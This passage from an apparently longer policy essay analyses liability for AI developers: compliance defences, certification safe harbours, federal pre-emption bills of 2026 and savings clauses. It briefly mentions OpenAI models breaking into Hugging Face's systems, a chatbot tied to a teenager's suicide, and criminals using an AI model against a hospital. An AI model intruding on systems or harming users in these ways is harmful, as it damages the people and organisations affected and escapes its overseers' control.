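| How courts treat compliance | Saving in expected damages from the safeguard | Does the developer add it? |
|---|---|---|
| Complete defence | $0 | No |
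| Evidence of care | $60 million × the victims' chance of winning | Only if that chance exceeds about 42% |
| Irrelevant | $60 million | Yes |

A complete defence lets companies plan, and it works well if the standard already requires every worthwhile precaution. Michigan adopted one for drugs in 1995, protecting manufacturers from liability for nearly all products the FDA had approved. The law blocked Michigan patients' claims over the painkiller Vioxx, which Merck withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. Merck later agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle claims from across the country. Michigan repealed the protection in 2023.

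American courts more often treat compliance as evidence, as they did with the patrol car in *Dawson v. Chrysler*. Compliance is irrelevant under the strictest forms of liability. A company that damages a house by blasting rock usually has to pay even if it followed every rule.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive takes a middle position. Courts consider safety rules when deciding whether a product is defective, but a manufacturer has a complete defence only if obeying the law caused the defect. For example, a chatbot company could not escape liability merely because the law did not require a system to detect suicide risk.

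### Safe harbours for AI developers

Under SB 813, a 2025 California bill, the attorney general would designate private organisations to certify AI developers. AI Frontiers describes the bill as shielding developers that comply with outside standards from liability, even if those standards are not part of the law.

The policy analyst Dean Ball (2025) makes a similar proposal in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Government would authorise and oversee several competing private bodies. A developer that chose to join one would have to meet a heightened standard of care. In return, it would be protected from tort claims over users' misuse of its models, though it would remain liable under civil rights and consumer protection law.

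The hospital whose network was shut down by criminals using an AI model would therefore probably lose its claim against a certified developer. Hugging Face would not, because no user misused the OpenAI models that broke into its systems. The suicide cases would be harder to classify. OpenAI has argued that Adam Raine's misuse of ChatGPT contributed to his death, so a court would have to decide whether a teenager who confides in a chatbot is misusing it.

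Critics object that safe harbours keep weak standards in place. A certified company has little reason to do more and has a reason to oppose a stricter standard. The median AI safety framework scored only 18% in the 2025 evaluation, so a safe harbour based on common practice would protect companies that leave out most of what the evaluators looked for.

Ball replies that legislation freezes standards too. Developers adjust some models almost weekly, and many legal thresholds based on a model's size did not account for reasoning models, which gain much of their ability from later training. Private bodies could revise their standards faster than a legislature and compete to find better methods.

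Certifiers might also compete to be lenient, since developers would choose their own overseer. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate the mortgage investments they sold, and the agencies gave top ratings to many risky ones. Ball includes safeguards against this, but they depend on a government office that can tell a good certifier from a poor one. That requires much of the expertise that private governance was supposed to make unnecessary.

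Legislators could reduce the danger by having certification create a presumption of care that victims can rebut. The protection could also expire after a year, and a developer could lose it by ignoring a risk it knew about. Developers would be less certain of their protection, but they would have a reason to fix problems the certifier missed.

### Federal pre-emption in December 2026

Congress can end state suits by displacing state law (pre-emption), but it has not done so for AI. The main attempts so far have been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

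Supporters of pre-emption want one set of rules for products that companies sell nationwide. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It also estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate relies on the group's own assumptions about how fast AI would spread.

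Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal law would override a state law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no power to override state law. Neither measure bars tort claims, but a developer sued in tort could similarly argue that the claim conflicts with federal law.

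The leading bill comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their first draft, in June, would have placed a three-year ban on state laws on developing AI models. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the draft expressly preserved common-law remedies, including product liability claims.

The revised version, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risks. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) identifies SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets, and says the bill preserves "generally applicable laws". LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House sent it to committee on 23 July. In November, Trahan proposed changing the clause so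 that state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. Broadband Breakfast reported on 29 November that she had not yet released the full text.

Senators are negotiating a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would let the government block unsafe models, override state AI laws, and give developers a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophes.

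| Measure | Status | Effect on state AI statutes | Effect on state tort claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14365 | In force | Court challenges; loss of some federal funds | None directly |
| FTC policy statement | Proposed | Would treat conflicting laws as pre-empted | None directly |
| White House framework | Recommendation to Congress | Would replace many with a national standard | Would bar some claims against developers |
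| June draft by Obernolte and Trahan | Replaced by the FRONTIER Act | Would bar laws on model development for three years | Expressly preserved |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | In committee | Would bar new duties in three areas | Mostly preserved, as generally applicable law |
| FRONTIER Act, November revision | Outline published | Would displace only less protective laws | Probably preserved |
| Senate negotiators' bill | No text published by mid-September | Would override them | Unknown |

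The FRONTIER Act as introduced could still limit what a claimant can do. If it displaced SB 53, the hospital could no longer use a breach of SB 53 to help prove negligence, but it could point to the bill's requirement that large developers follow their own frameworks. The bill would also make the Commerce Department's emergency orders the only way for "any federal actor" to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer might argue that "any federal actor" includes federal judges, which would rule out a private injunction in federal court.

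### How much would a savings clause save?

A savings clause preserves other laws, and its wording can decide whether an injured person has a claim. Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, found little agreement about what "generally applicable" means for AI. SB 53 almost certainly would not qualify, because it applies only to AI companies. It is less clear how courts would treat an old law that happens to burden AI more than other technologies, and Bullock expects years of litigation and conflicting rulings. Ordinary negligence law should qualify. California's AB 316, which stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, might not survive a broad ban because it applies only to AI.

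Whether private suits survive also depends on how a federal law words its limits on states. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst during a patient's heart procedure. The FDA had approved the device, and federal law barred states from adding "requirements" for it. The Supreme Court held that tort duties were requirements, so the patient's claims failed. But in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), about a woman killed by a boat's propeller, the Court held that a ban on any state "law or regulation" did not cover tort claims. According to an analysis published by the Senate Commerce Committee, one AI proposal would leave victims with no claim against developers, because "regulating" includes tort law.

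Even a clear savings clause may not preserve private suits. Alexis Geier hit a tree in a 1987 Honda that had no airbag and sued the company for leaving it out. Federal safety law had a savings clause, under which meeting federal standards did not remove common-law liability. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected the claim anyway, because the regulator had deliberately let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints. If a federal AI rule deliberately let developers choose among several safeguards, a jury might likewise be unable to hold a developer liable for choosing the wrong one.

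### Pre-emption without a regulator

The worst outcome would be for Congress to bar private claims without creating an authority to replace them. The White House framework of March 2026 comes closest to this. It would shield developers from lawsuits, displace state laws on their liability and avoid creating a new federal rulemaking agency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). The recommendations are not binding, as Crossan, Franco and Serafino point out in *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

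Congress did something similar for guns in 2005, when it barred most suits against manufacturers and dealers over crimes committed with their products and ordered courts to dismiss pending ones. The federal consumer product safety agency has no authority over guns. Supporters argued that a company should not pay for a criminal's choices, and the law kept some exceptions, including claims over certain defects. But no regulator can now make a manufacturer adopt a design that is harder for criminals to misuse, and in most cases victims can't either. A general shield for AI developers would leave victims of AI-assisted cyberattacks in much the same position.

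The FRONTIER Act is a better bargain because it would create a federal regulator, with licensed private bodies to assess the largest developers. But the regulator would have 180 days to write its main rules, and agencies often miss such deadlines. If state duties lapsed as soon as the bill passed, developers could temporarily face neither state nor federal rules. Congress could avoid this by delaying pre-emption until the federal rules apply. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* adds that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations, which would leave the new regulator less informed.

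The worst case has become less likely in Congress. The Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and Democrats will control the House from January 2027. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft that would make it easier to sue developers. Republicans also disagree among themselves. According to Alston & Bird, Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft differs from the White House's position on developers' liability and would repeal Section 230.

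The federal government can also discourage state legislation without pre-empting it. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* reports that a Missouri bill on AI liability met resistance because the state might have lost $900 million in broadband funding. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department.

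### What would a new regulator inherit?

A regulator that gains authority after years of litigation can start with evidence that would otherwise take it years to collect. In 1998, Minnesota and a private health insurer settled a suit against the tobacco companies, and the settlement required the companies to open millions of pages of internal documents to the public. A federal judge drew on such documents in finding that the industry had engaged in decades of deception, and Congress cited those findings when it gave the FDA power over tobacco in 2009.

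Confidential settlements can keep evidence from a regulator. Brooke Melton died in 2010 when her Chevrolet crashed after its ignition switch slipped out of position. An engineer working for her parents found that General Motors had changed the switch in later cars without changing the part number. The federal safety regulator had twice decided not to investigate crashes in these cars. General Motors settled with her parents confidentially in September 2013 and began a recall only the following February. Its compensation fund eventually accepted 124 death claims.

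Character.AI's confidential settlement could hide evidence in the same way. A judge can allow claimants to share confidential documents with a regulator, and this permission is much easier to get in the first confidentiality order than after a settlement. Florida went further in 1990 and made agreements unenforceable if they conceal a public hazard.

Lawsuits also leave a regulator with legal arguments that have been tested in court. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, argues that American courts are concluding by different routes, including product liability and agency law, that technology companies are responsible for what their AI systems do. This reading is generous, since only one of the four leading cases Hilbert discusses, K.G.M.'s, has produced a verdict, and that verdict is under appeal. A regulator can use the questions these courts have asked, such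 as who chose a system's objective and who decided how to deploy it, but few of the answers are final.

Litigation also trains people. Lawyers and engineers who have spent years reading one company's test records would be useful to an agency like the EU's AI Office. However, defendants might call them biased, and private firms can pay them more. The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have let the federal AI testing centre pay critical technical experts more than normal government salaries, and would have raised the centre's yearly funding from $15 million to $100 million.

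Court orders can outlast the circumstances that justified them. The Meta consent judgment runs for ten years, so a future regulator may want different limits while Meta is still bound by the old ones. Orders can also conflict with regulation in other countries. The New York order that made OpenAI keep deleted ChatGPT conversations was hard to reconcile with Europeans' right to have their data erased. American judges can change a continuing order when the law or the facts change significantly, but someone has to request the change. If the order let a new regulator make that request directly, the regulator would not have to persuade the original parties to reopen the case.
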